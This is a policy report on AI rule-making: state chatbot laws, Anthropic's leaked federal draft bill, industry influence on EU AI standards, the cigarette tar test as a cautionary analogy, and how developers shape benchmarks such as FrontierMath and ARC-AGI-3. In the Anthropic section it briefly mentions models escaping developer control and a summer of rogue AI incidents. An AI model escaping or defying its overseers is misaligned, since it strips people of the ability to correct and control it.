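In March, Transformer wrote that Nebraska's bill was likely to die in committee, but the governor signed it on 14 April, according to AI Law Wiki's *News April 14 2026* (2026). Colorado's governor signed HB 1263 on 29 May, and Hawaii's governor told legislators in *Gov. Msg. No. 1350* (Green, 2026) that he had signed SB 3001 on 14 July. Georgia and Idaho were also among the 11 states that had passed chatbot laws by June, but Arizona was not, according to *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026).

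Eichen and Leong considered the new laws more alike than different. They identified scope as the most important difference and put the laws in Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska in the broadest group. Those laws cover any publicly available service that primarily simulates human conversation, even if it wasn't designed as a companion. So three of the bills that critics called weak, those in Colorado, Idaho and Nebraska, cover more kinds of chatbot than Hawaii's final Act, at least before exemptions.

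Judgments of Colorado's law depend on what it is compared with. Healthier Colorado's *Governor Polis Signs Bill to Protect Users from Harms of Conversational AI* (2026) called it the strongest child-safety law of its kind in the country. Murray reported that some advocates of tight regulation thought the final version did not go far enough. Both could be right if every other state's law was even weaker.

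In a state that had no chatbot law, even a modest one adds protection. But one critic, Sam Hiner, executive director of the Young People's Alliance, told Transformer that legislators would "feel like they did their job" and move on, leaving minors without adequate protection. If so, a weak law would be worse than a year's delay, but only where a stronger bill had a realistic chance of passing. Hawaii had such a bill, HB 1782, which allowed private lawsuits and required reasonable measures to establish users' ages. Hiner's group had flown in to support it.

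### The advocates' own model bill

Consumer and privacy groups have written a competing text. The Consumer Federation of America's *The People-First Chatbot Bill* is openly labelled "Model Legislation" and lists endorsements from more than 70 organisations working on consumer protection, digital rights, labour, child safety, sexual violence and other issues.

*People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026), from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), treats chatbots as products. It compares a harmful chatbot to a charger that starts a fire or an airbag that fails in a crash, and argues that the company should be accountable in the same way. Google's testimony instead presents the law as a minimum set of safeguards, most of which a careful company already has.

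The advocates also intend their bill to protect all users. Oregon's law and similar laws give everyone a few basic protections but reserve most of the detailed rules for minors. An adult who became dependent on a chatbot would get little protection from rules that apply only when a company knows the user is under 18.

Campaign groups have interests too. A group may care about one harm and give little thought to the cost of preventing it, or it may want a bill that attracts members and donors. But these groups don't sell the product the bill would regulate, and they put their names on the text, so legislators know whom to question. Legislators in Hawaii also knew whom to question when Google testified there. In the other states, Transformer could not find out what part Google had played.

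### The bill that Anthropic circulated

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft represented the proposals in the company's *Advanced AI Framework*, which it had promoted since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

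Congress already had a bill on the subject, the FRONTIER Act. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had circulated a discussion draft in June and introduced the bill in July. Both the bill and Anthropic's proposal would require developers of the most powerful models to submit to outside evaluation. Federal testing is still voluntary, so Anthropic was proposing a stricter testing rule for itself and its competitors.

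The two bills differ on who may evaluate AI models. The FRONTIER Act has standards and licensing requirements for evaluators, whereas Anthropic's draft would have them register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves, as Hashim (2026) explained in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. Anthropic's draft would never let the department set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model.

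Developers could pay their own evaluators, provided that the payment did not depend on the result. That condition would prevent a bonus for a favourable report, but a developer could still hire someone more lenient the following year, so an evaluator who wanted to keep the contract would have a reason to be lenient.

An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing the assessment. Under that wording, an evaluator who found the risk in the first week of a two-month assessment could wait until the end to report it.

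The bill covers a narrow set of risks. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the government could block a model's release or use only if the risk is foreseeable and imminent. The risk must also involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and it must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. For example, the government could not use the bill to stop the release of a model that could help criminals carry out a cyberattack that would cause $800 million in damage and injure nobody.

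Politico noted that Anthropic's figures mirror California's AI laws, including SB 53. But SB 53 uses them to define the catastrophic risks that developers must address in their published safety policies and reports, so a high threshold limits what a company has to write about. In the federal draft, a high threshold would limit when the government could keep a dangerous model off the market.

Even above the threshold, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to issue the order, making its own detailed case separately from the evaluator's findings. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator, although judges often give some weight to an agency's technical expertise. The court would also have to consider the harm a blocking order would cause the developer, users and the public. No other federal agency or official could suspend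 a model.

The two bills treat state law mostly the same way. Both would preempt laws aimed at the most powerful models, such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Both would leave child-safety laws in place, so the main provisions of the new chatbot laws for minors would probably survive. Anthropic's draft would preempt state rules on subjects including public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Unlike FRONTIER, it would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

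### What the critics objected to

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, predicted that self-certified evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". This could happen even if nobody is corrupt, because if the law treats every registered evaluator as equal, a developer gets the same legal benefit from a superficial evaluation as from a thorough one, and the superficial one is cheaper. Licensing would exclude the worst evaluators, but a weak licensing test would leave much of the problem in place.

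Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI advocacy group, said the draft bill made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that it required the court to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it available. He also thought the bill would probably make a blocking order harder to obtain than under existing law, because it would both close off state courts and legislatures and raise obstacles at the federal level.

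The draft lists only one side of the balance and omits the harm of inaction, which would have taken a single phrase to add. A defender could reasonably answer that in most hearings the judge would hear plenty about that harm anyway, because the Commerce Department would have to prove a severe and imminent danger, but this doesn't explain why the draft leaves it out.

The case for involving a court is better. If officials could halt a release on their own authority, they could use safety powers to punish a developer they disliked, and judges are a normal protection against that. Hashim thought the draft was clearly the work of a company that "a capricious executive branch" had targeted. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that Anthropic feared such treatment but thought the fear had distorted its priorities, making it worry more about the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than about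 whether the government could enforce them against everyone.

Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing research institute, objected to preempting state laws with federal rules that officials could not update. State legislatures can respond when new dangers appear. Anthropic's draft would take away much of that power without giving it to the Commerce Department, and any stronger rule would need another act of Congress. Hashim considered this indefensible for a company whose co-founder, Jack Clark, thought AI might be able to improve itself without human help within a year.

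Hashim conceded that Anthropic's draft was better than FRONTIER in some respects. It had good provisions on developers' security, and it covered models that escape containment and the risks of automating AI research. Developers see these problems up close, and companies say they bring this kind of expertise to rule-making. A developer can use that expertise to write useful clauses about these dangers and still write a self-serving clause about who may act on them.

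Critics had also been unhappy with the bill they were now using for comparison. The discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June proposed to preempt state laws for three years, and one safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. By October, FRONTIER looked strong compared with Anthropic's text. Hashim argued that the political situation had changed too, because stronger state laws were imminent after a summer of incidents involving rogue AI systems, and a weak federal law would block them.

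### Anthropic's defence and Amodei's account

Anthropic at first defended the draft's content. A spokesperson told Politico that it contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". After several days of criticism, Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said the wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that future proposals would address some of the other objections.

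On 7 December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a fuller explanation. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* reported that some congressional offices had asked Anthropic for language reflecting its approach. Amodei said the team then went beyond its task by turning the concepts into a complete document, and that it made the preemption language too broad. He described the document as short of a formal bill and said he had not read it. He added that the company's position on regulation had not changed.

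If offices did ask for the text, the episode is a good example of lobbying as free labour. But the report doesn't name those offices or give their account. Even if they did ask, it would still be unclear how much they wanted Anthropic to write, which is where Amodei says his team went wrong.

Amodei's account is harder to reconcile with the October statement, in which the spokesperson said that the draft represented the company's June framework. Amodei said that part of the draft was broader than it should have been. Both can be true if the framework supported federal preemption in general terms and the team settled the details while drafting. Someone can prefer one national standard to fifty state ones without agreeing that state courts should be unable to stop a dangerous model. The person who writes the clause decides whether courts keep that power, and a busy legislator may not notice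 that a choice was made.

In this case, somebody leaked the draft, so other people noticed before any member of Congress had introduced it, and Anthropic promised to change it. In Hawaii, Google's proposals were in the public file by the first committee vote, but campaigners did not start seeking changes until weeks later.

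## Who writes technical standards for AI?

In the EU, one committee drafts most of the technical standards for AI: Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. European committees have written harmonised standards since the 1980s, mainly on product safety, such as whether a toy burns too easily. The AI Act is the first law to use them for fundamental rights as well. JTC 21's experts must therefore address questions such as how to look for discrimination in a recruitment tool and how much to allow.

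### From request to citation

A harmonised standard normally goes through seven steps:

1. The Commission sends a request. It made its first request for AI standards in May 2023, before the Act was final, and replaced it in 2025. CEN and CENELEC accepted, and must report every six months on their progress and on how they have involved small companies and civil society.
2. National standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France, appoint experts and send delegations. Each runs a "mirror committee" at home to agree the country's position.
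3. Working groups write the draft. JTC 21 has five, and their members speak for themselves or their employers, not for their countries.
4. CEN and CENELEC open a public enquiry. Anyone can comment through a national body, and the national bodies decide whether they support the draft.
5. The national bodies hold a formal vote on the revised text.
6. The Commission assesses the result against the Act and its own request.
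7. If satisfied, the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal, which creates the presumption of conformity.

Only national bodies vote. Four European organisations, representing small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions, have a right to take part and receive EU money to do so. According to the European Commission, their average annual grants range from €366,000 for the trade unions to €1.65 million for small businesses, and these grants have to cover work on standards of every kind.

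Much of the influence on a standard comes before any vote. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who long took part in standard-setting, said that drafting often begins with an empty page and a call for contributions. A company with an internal policy on testing can offer it as a first draft, and everyone else then has to argue for changes. Shrishak's remark appears in *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory.

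The Commission tries to catch problems before the final assessment. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found faults in their level of detail, scope and how they fitted together. Their checklist requires reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. The JRC expects some standards to let providers choose their own metrics, which will be hard to reconcile with those requirements.

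### The fight over a starting text

JTC 21 sometimes started from existing documents. Its published work plan showed that more than a third of its projects closely resembled documents from ISO and IEC, the two main global standards bodies. Corporate Europe Observatory found a named editor for seven of those documents, and six of the editors worked for companies.

One candidate for reuse was ISO/IEC 42001, a global standard on how an organisation should manage AI. An expert who worked on both committees described "a big push from the US, from Big Tech" to adopt it as Europe's quality management standard. A Microsoft employee had edited the global standard and was also JTC 21's editor for the European one.

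The problem was that "risk" in ISO/IEC 42001 means risk to the organisation, whereas the AI Act is concerned with risk to people's health, safety and rights. If a recruitment tool unfairly rejects older applicants, a company using the ISO meaning could weigh the chance of a lawsuit against the money the tool saves. Under the AI Act's meaning, the harm to the applicants counts even if none of them sues.

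The Commission ruled the global standard unsuitable. JTC 21's members agreed to go through it line by line, keeping what fitted and replacing the rest, and the argument delayed the work by more than a year. In October 2026 the Commission cited the European quality management standard that followed, EN 18286. Public officials had therefore stopped an industry-edited text from becoming the rule, although it was still the starting point. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected large companies of wanting the delay because they preferred to settle matters at ISO, but the investigation includes no direct evidence of that.

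### How many of the experts work for companies?

Corporate Europe Observatory identified 143 people who appeared to be members of JTC 21. Of these, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society. More than half of the corporate representatives were European, but most European companies had only one representative, while Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four each.

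The group built the sample mainly by searching LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21". It added people other members had mentioned in posts and a few it found through conference pages. It could not confirm every claim of membership, and it missed anyone who did not mention the work publicly. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) put the number of registered experts at more than 200.

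If the committee had exactly 200 members, the share from companies and consultancies could be anywhere from 39%, if none of the 57 missing experts worked in business, to 68%, if all of them did. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect a bias in who advertises their membership, but that seems too confident, since a consultant has more to gain from a LinkedIn profile than a civil servant does.

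In the same response, the Commission acknowledged that industry was in the majority. It called this a functional feature of highly technical documents, and said that civil society had far more experts working on AI standards than on other safety standards. A year later, however, it told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. It cited a questionnaire that JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness launched in March 2025.

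The two counts may differ partly because of how they treat consultants. Corporate Europe Observatory grouped them with industry because their clients are unknown, while a self-employed consultant filling in a questionnaire could reasonably tick "independent". The questionnaire's results are on an internal platform that requires a login, so outsiders can't check this explanation.

CEN and CENELEC did not give Corporate Europe Observatory a list of members. In a statement attached to the Commission's reply to the Ombudsman, they cited their rule against sharing working documents outside the bodies involved and said the public enquiry is open to everyone. They also said they had done more than usual to inform the public about the AI standards, through a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (CEN-CENELEC JTC 21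 Task Group Inclusiveness, 2025) tells readers that all current projects are confidential and refers them to their national body for details.

### What committee members describe

A head count is a poor guide to who does the work. An officer on one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people there kept track of AI standards and at most five wrote them. The investigation drew on interviews with more than ten people involved in European AI standards. Several were anonymous and several came from campaign or consumer groups, so it leans towards critics. Sebastian Hallensleben, then chair of JTC 21, spoke on the record and agreed that large corporations usually have more resources than non-profit participants, "even when the latter mobilise everything they can".

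Several interviewees described how a multinational can gain extra influence by joining the national body of every country where it has a branch. Its employees can then attend as experts from different countries. One expert remembered seeing people from seven countries raise their hands to make much the same point, then realising that "they all have the same line manager". Participants hear only a speaker's name and country, which makes a shared employer hard to spot.

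National committees matter most for the votes. Industry held more than half the places on the French committee and 30 of the 52 on the Dutch one. Civil society had two of the 89 places on the committee in the UK, which still takes part despite Brexit. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. A head of delegation must present the position agreed at home, and breaking that rule would be serious, but they will usually have helped to shape that position.

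For the doctoral thesis *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, Gornet (2025) interviewed JTC 21 experts and found that those from large companies tended to work in teams, while academics and civil society experts struggled to find time and money. She also noticed that the committee avoided difficult value judgements by keeping its texts general, and warned that the main standard on trustworthy AI might largely repeat the law it was supposed to explain. A vague standard suits a company that wants freedom, but the vagueness could equally come from engineers who don't feel entitled to decide what counts as fair.

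The European Commission, like companies, applies pressure to AI standard-setting. In *European standardization in flux*, Hennessy and Mügge drew on ten interviews with Brussels policymakers and lobbyists and many informal conversations. They found that Commission officials had intervened in AI standards to an exceptional degree, joining working-group discussions, especially those on fundamental rights. They thought this gave the EU more control than people usually assume, but at some risk to the legitimacy of a system meant to be independent of government.

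### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, open up minutes and working documents, and secure a better balance of interests. Anjinho opened an inquiry that September. The Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that it wasn't responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how they produced it. In the letter that opened the inquiry, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Anjinho wrote that she found this difficult to reconcile with court rulings that require "detailed monitoring".

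The Commission replied in February 2026. It accepted the duty to monitor and said that seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21. On openness it gave little ground:

- A standard becomes part of EU law only when the Commission cites it, so the public has no special right to see drafts and minutes before then.
- Releasing those papers would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. (The two bodies' members sell the finished standards.)
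- The conflict-of-interest rules for the Commission's own expert groups would shut out companies that provide AI systems, along with expertise that the committee needs.

The last argument is a good reason not to ban people with conflicts of interest, but it isn't a reason to stop asking them to disclose those conflicts, since an engineer can state her employer and go on drafting. On the first argument, Anjinho noted in the European Ombudsman's April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the EU's Court of Justice had not decided whether the public interest might require access to documents from the drafting stage.

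The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account and meaningfully reviewed the substance of standards before approving them. She still encouraged the Commission to press those bodies for more transparency, and made a series of suggestions.

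The outcome clears the Commission of mismanaging its part, but it doesn't settle whether large companies dominate JTC 21, because the Ombudsman supervises EU institutions and the standards bodies are private associations. Her suggestions are also not binding. Under the bodies' code of conduct, participants who use information from outside the official minutes still must not reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent.

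### The decision to speed up drafting

By autumn 2025 the standards were well behind schedule. The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which oversee all their committees, met on 14–16 October and changed the procedure. They asked JTC 21 to form a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts and then show them to the working groups for final comments. They also allowed drafts that received a positive result at the public enquiry to skip the formal vote.

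The second change can delay the committee's response to comments from the enquiry. Normally the committee uses these comments to revise the text before the formal vote. Under the new procedure, if there is no formal vote, the committee will deal with them "in the next version of the standards", according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A consumer group could point out a serious gap during the enquiry, and companies could still obtain the presumption of conformity from a text with that gap, provided that the Commission cited the standard. The Commission nevertheless named the enquiry as one of the safeguards in its reply to the Ombudsman four months later.

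The leaders of several of the AI standards projects objected within days. MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025) reported that they wanted the consensus process restored and thought that handing the drafts to selected experts broke the bodies' own rules. Under consensus, a standards body tries to resolve serious objections instead of outvoting the objectors. The process is slow, and it gives a participant with only one seat some power to insist that its objections be answered.

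CEN and CENELEC called the measures exceptional and temporary. They said the working groups would still see each draft, the enquiry would remain open to all, and work on the next version would start immediately after publication. They had reason to hurry because the high-risk duties were then due to begin in August 2026. Without standards, companies would have had to work out compliance for themselves, which is easier for those with large legal departments.

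It is unclear who gained from the smaller group. Fewer seats could stop a multinational from filling the group with its own representatives, but many of the "already-active experts" are likely paid by their employers to take part.

### Where the standards stand now

The Digital Omnibus has since moved that deadline to December 2027 for systems such as recruitment tools and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Under the Commission's original proposal of November 2025, the duties would have begun a set time after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were ready, and no later than these two dates. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. This was safer because under the Commission's version, anyone who slowed the committee could also have delayed the law.

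EN 18286 entered its enquiry in late 2025 and took legal effect in October 2026, so the last stages took about a year. At that pace, a standard that enters its enquiry in early 2027 would take legal effect shortly after the duties for recruitment tools begin. CEN and CENELEC had aimed to make the main standards available by the end of 2026, but the one on accuracy was still a draft when DIN opened its national project in August. The delay has given the committee time to return to its normal procedure for any text that has not yet gone to enquiry.

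### Other arrangements in the United States and China

American companies mostly follow AI standards by choice. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, is the government's main author of these standards. NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 after 18 months of workshops and public drafts, which drew about 400 sets of comments from more than 240 organisations. Many of these organisations were companies, but NIST's staff decided what went into the text, and anyone could read the comments. The framework describes good practice in general terms and does not set a pass mark.

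Formal standards in the United States come from private bodies, much as in Europe. In 2025 NIST began trying out "zero drafts", in which its staff gather suggestions from the public, write a first version of a standard and pass it to a private body to finish. This gives a public agency the advantage Shrishak described of writing the first draft.

Voluntary documents can acquire legal weight. The Texas AI law that took effect in January 2026 offers a defence to some companies that find their own violations and substantially comply with the "most recent version" of NIST's guidance on generative AI, or with another recognised framework. NIST can therefore change what qualifies for this defence by updating its guidance, without a vote by the Texas legislature.

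NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models by agreement with their developers. The Commerce Department reorganised the former AI Safety Institute under that name in June 2025. The department made the centre industry's main government contact for AI testing and told it to guard American companies against burdensome foreign regulation. Having both jobs may make it awkward for the centre to support a strict international standard.

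In China, the state directs the writing of technical standards, and companies openly take part. Government-supervised committees manage national standards, and the foreword of each standard lists the organisations and people who drafted it, regularly including companies. In 2019, SenseTime, which sells facial recognition, led a group of 27 organisations, including Tencent, that was drafting a national standard for the technology.

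Chinese documents also set the kind of numerical thresholds that European ones have avoided. In 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee published security requirements for generative AI services. Providers had to test their models on at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90% of the answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of the questions on a list of forbidden ones, and no more than 5% of those on a list of permitted ones. Providers could run the tests themselves. Acceptable answers had to respect the state's "core socialist values", so a precise standard does not necessarily protect the public.

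A Chinese reader can learn which companies helped draft a standard, but a European reader usually can't. A list of names doesn't show what each company asked for or whether it got it. Published drafts and attributed comments, such as those NIST publishes, come closer to showing this.

### How the cigarette test misled smokers

For decades, governments tested cigarettes with a method that suited the companies selling them. A machine took a two-second, 35-millilitre puff once a minute until it had smoked the cigarette down to a set length. A pad trapped the smoke particles, and technicians weighed them and subtracted the water and nicotine. Packets and advertisements listed the remainder as "tar".

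Chemists at the American Tobacco Company had described those puffs in 1936. The US Federal Trade Commission adopted them for its official test in 1967, and ISO later standardised nearly the same procedure. From the 1990s, EU law limited tar levels and required manufacturers to measure tar by the ISO method. A 2001 directive lowered the limit to 10 milligrams per cigarette.

The machine always smoked in the same way, but people who wanted more nicotine took larger and more frequent puffs. Manufacturers had also begun to put tiny holes in the filters, which let in air and diluted the smoke. The machine's holder left the holes open, but smokers often covered them with their lips or fingers.

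In a simplified calculation, if air through the holes makes up 80% of a 35-millilitre puff, the machine draws only 7 millilitres of undiluted smoke. A smoker who covers all the holes gets 35 millilitres, five times as much, from a cigarette with the same figure on the packet. Canada introduced a more intense test that closes the holes and takes 55-millilitre puffs every 30 seconds. In 2018 the Dutch public health institute RIVM used this test on cigarettes sold in the Netherlands and found at least twice as much tar as the ISO method had, and more than 20 times as much in some brands.

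*Whose standard is it, anyway?* (Bialous and Yach, 2001) traced the tobacco industry's part in writing ISO standards, using internal documents that companies had released because of lawsuits. It found that the companies worked through CORESTA, an industry research association, which did much of the underlying science and proposed methods that ISO then turned into standards. Industry scientists also sat on ISO's tobacco committee. In 2006, US federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the major manufacturers had known that smokers compensated for weaker smoke and had still marketed "light" cigarettes as less harmful.

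The test gave repeatable results, and the Federal Trade Commission said from the start that it didn't measure what a person inhaled. But smokers took the numbers as a guide to their health, and some switched to a lighter brand instead of quitting. In 2001 the US National Cancer Institute found no convincing evidence that decades of changes in cigarette design had reduced disease in any important way. The Commission withdrew its support for the test in 2008. ISO published a method that simulates more intense smoking in 2018, but the EU's 2014 tobacco directive had kept the older methods for its legal limits.

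### How far the comparison with AI holds

The cigarette case shows that an accurate, repeatable and internationally agreed measurement can still mislead the public and benefit the companies whose products it measures. The same could happen with AI if a standard prescribed test conditions that differed from normal use. A recruitment tool might do well on tidy, complete CVs and badly on the ones people actually send. The provider could then improve the tool's score on tidy CVs, much as cigarette manufacturers ventilated their filters, without treating applicants any better.

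The two cases differ greatly, though. One industry with one interest supplied most of the expertise on cigarette smoke, while JTC 21 includes competing AI companies, companies that buy AI and lose money if it doesn't work, consumer groups, trade unions and Commission officials. The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 shows that those officials can reject a text that large companies want. Nobody has produced internal documents showing that AI developers promoted a standard while knowing that it misreported the danger, but in the tobacco case such documents became public only after decades of litigation.

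The tobacco committee fixed one narrow procedure, and manufacturers designed their products around it, so buyers had a common figure but a flawed one. JTC 21 is more likely to fail by setting European standards that are too general. If they stay as general as Gornet feared, each provider will choose its own procedure, and buyers will have no common figure to compare.

In both cases the remedy depends on comparing test results with what happens in use. For cigarettes, researchers could eventually do this themselves by studying smokers. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor performance after sale, so the evidence should exist sooner, but the provider will collect it.

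## What happens when developers build or pay for benchmarks?

If European standards let each provider choose how to measure accuracy, buyers and officials will need another way to compare systems. Public benchmarks are the obvious candidate. Developers already cite them when they launch a model, and some use them in their safety frameworks to judge how dangerous a model might be.

Developers can also influence the benchmarks themselves by choosing the tasks, paying for them, seeing the questions in advance, setting the test conditions, deciding which scores to publish, and announcing that a benchmark is no longer worth using. Each of these has happened in at least one well-documented case, and in some cases the developer improved the test.

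### Choosing the tasks

SWE-bench, a coding benchmark from 2023, uses real bug reports from 12 open-source projects. A model gets the report and the code from before the repair, and has to write a fix. It passes if the fix satisfies the tests that the project's programmers wrote for their own repair and doesn't break anything else. The model can't see those tests.

OpenAI suspected that some tasks in the coding benchmark SWE-bench were impossible. In one, a solution could pass the hidden test only if it produced a warning message with exact wording that wasn't in the bug report. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how OpenAI had 93 software developers check 1,699 tasks, with three people reviewing each. OpenAI dropped any task in which at least one reviewer found a serious fault, which removed 68% of them. OpenAI and the benchmark's creators then built SWE-bench Verified from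 500 of the remaining tasks.

The best score for OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 16% on the old version to 33.2% on the new one. Because OpenAI had deleted two-thirds of the tasks itself, the increase deserved scrutiny. OpenAI checked whether it had merely kept the easy tasks by comparing scores within each band of difficulty. Those scores rose too, as they should if the deleted tasks were impossible and not just hard. OpenAI also published the reviewers' labels. Removing impossible tasks helps every company's models, so the change gave OpenAI no obvious advantage over its rivals.

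OpenAI also had a safety reason for the work. It used SWE-bench in its safety framework to track how well models could work on their own, and impossible tasks make a model look less capable, and so less dangerous, than it is.

### Paying for the questions and seeing them

In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished problems written by professional mathematicians. The next month OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25.2%, compared with a previous best of 2.0%, as The Decoder reported. The public learned only around then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

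The terms of the deal came out in January 2025, after *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complained that the mathematicians had not known who was paying. The mathematicians had signed agreements to keep the problems secret, and according to the post, most of them probably expected only Epoch to use their work.

Epoch AI then set out the facts in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see the problems and solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising. Epoch could test any company's models, but it could not show the questions to others without OpenAI's written permission. It had also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, and received it shortly before the o3 announcement. The contract had not stopped Epoch from telling the mathematicians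 that an AI company was the sponsor, and Epoch accepted that it should have been more open with them.

A developer can benefit from having a benchmark's answers without training a model on them. It could use the problems to choose between versions of a model, or to find out which kinds of mathematics its models need more training in. OpenAI also ran the o3 test itself. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives several possible reasons why OpenAI's scores differed from Epoch's, including more computing power and a different selection of problems.

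Epoch promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they began work, and to tell the public without being asked. The solutions it kept back also allow a test of whether OpenAI's access helped. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives results for GPT-5.4 Pro, a later OpenAI model, on the three easier tiers of the benchmark and on Tier 4, the hardest:

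| | Solved where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved where Epoch held them back |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 problems | 42% of 53 problems |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 problems | 55% of 20 problems |

Neither difference is statistically significant, and on Tier 4 the model did better on the problems that OpenAI had never seen. This makes large-scale cheating unlikely, but it does not rule out a modest advantage, because 53 problems are too few to detect one. By the usual calculation, the result for the easier tiers is consistent with anything from a 5-point disadvantage to a 25-point advantage.

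The benchmark contained ordinary mistakes despite Epoch's independence. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, which also states OpenAI's funding and access, reports that a new version released in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. By September the hardest tier was no longer useful for comparing the best models, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% on it.

For *FrontierMath Erdős*, one of Epoch's newer benchmarks, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 mathematical conjectures that were still unsolved in August 2026, so no sponsor could have had the solutions. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%.

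### Choosing the test conditions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple two-dimensional games that come without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal, and people can solve every game. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested every model through the same plain harness, which is software that passes the game to the model, sends back the model's moves and controls what the model can remember between moves.

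OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI blamed the low score on two features of the harness. The software discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again every turn. The software also dropped the oldest moves once the record of play passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI switched to the settings it uses in its own products, which keep the reasoning and summarise old material, and the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

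ARC Prize replied that it avoided company-specific settings to keep the comparison fair, according to The Decoder. Customers use OpenAI's models with those settings on, so the plain harness understated the performance they would get. But if every developer picks its own conditions, a high score may be due to the surrounding software, and rivals' scores are no longer comparable. Even the plain harness isn't perfectly neutral, since it disadvantages most the models trained to build on their earlier reasoning.

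ARC Prize now publishes scores from both standard and adapted harnesses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the September 2026 model scored 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. The choice of harness affected the score more than reasoning effort did. At low reasoning effort, Astra scored 17.5% on the standard harness and 98.0% on the adapted one.

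OpenAI's launch page reported a score of 99.9%, which is 92 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% two months earlier. But those scores came from different harnesses. On the same harness, the improvement was 55 points, which is still very large.

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% in November, again with the adapted harness. It scored 70.3% with the standard harness, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) gives 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with the standard harness. OpenAI therefore had the best-known score, although Anthropic's model scored higher when both used the same harness.

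Better software can raise the scores of Anthropic's models too. Strands Agents, which makes such software, reported a score of 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, whose official score was 30.16%.

### Publishing the best of 27 versions

On Chatbot Arena, a public website, a visitor types in a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns millions of these votes into a score for each model with a statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model, which takes account of the strength of a model's opponents. The chance that users prefer model A to model B depends on the gap between their scores:

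P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a lead of 100 points gives 64%.

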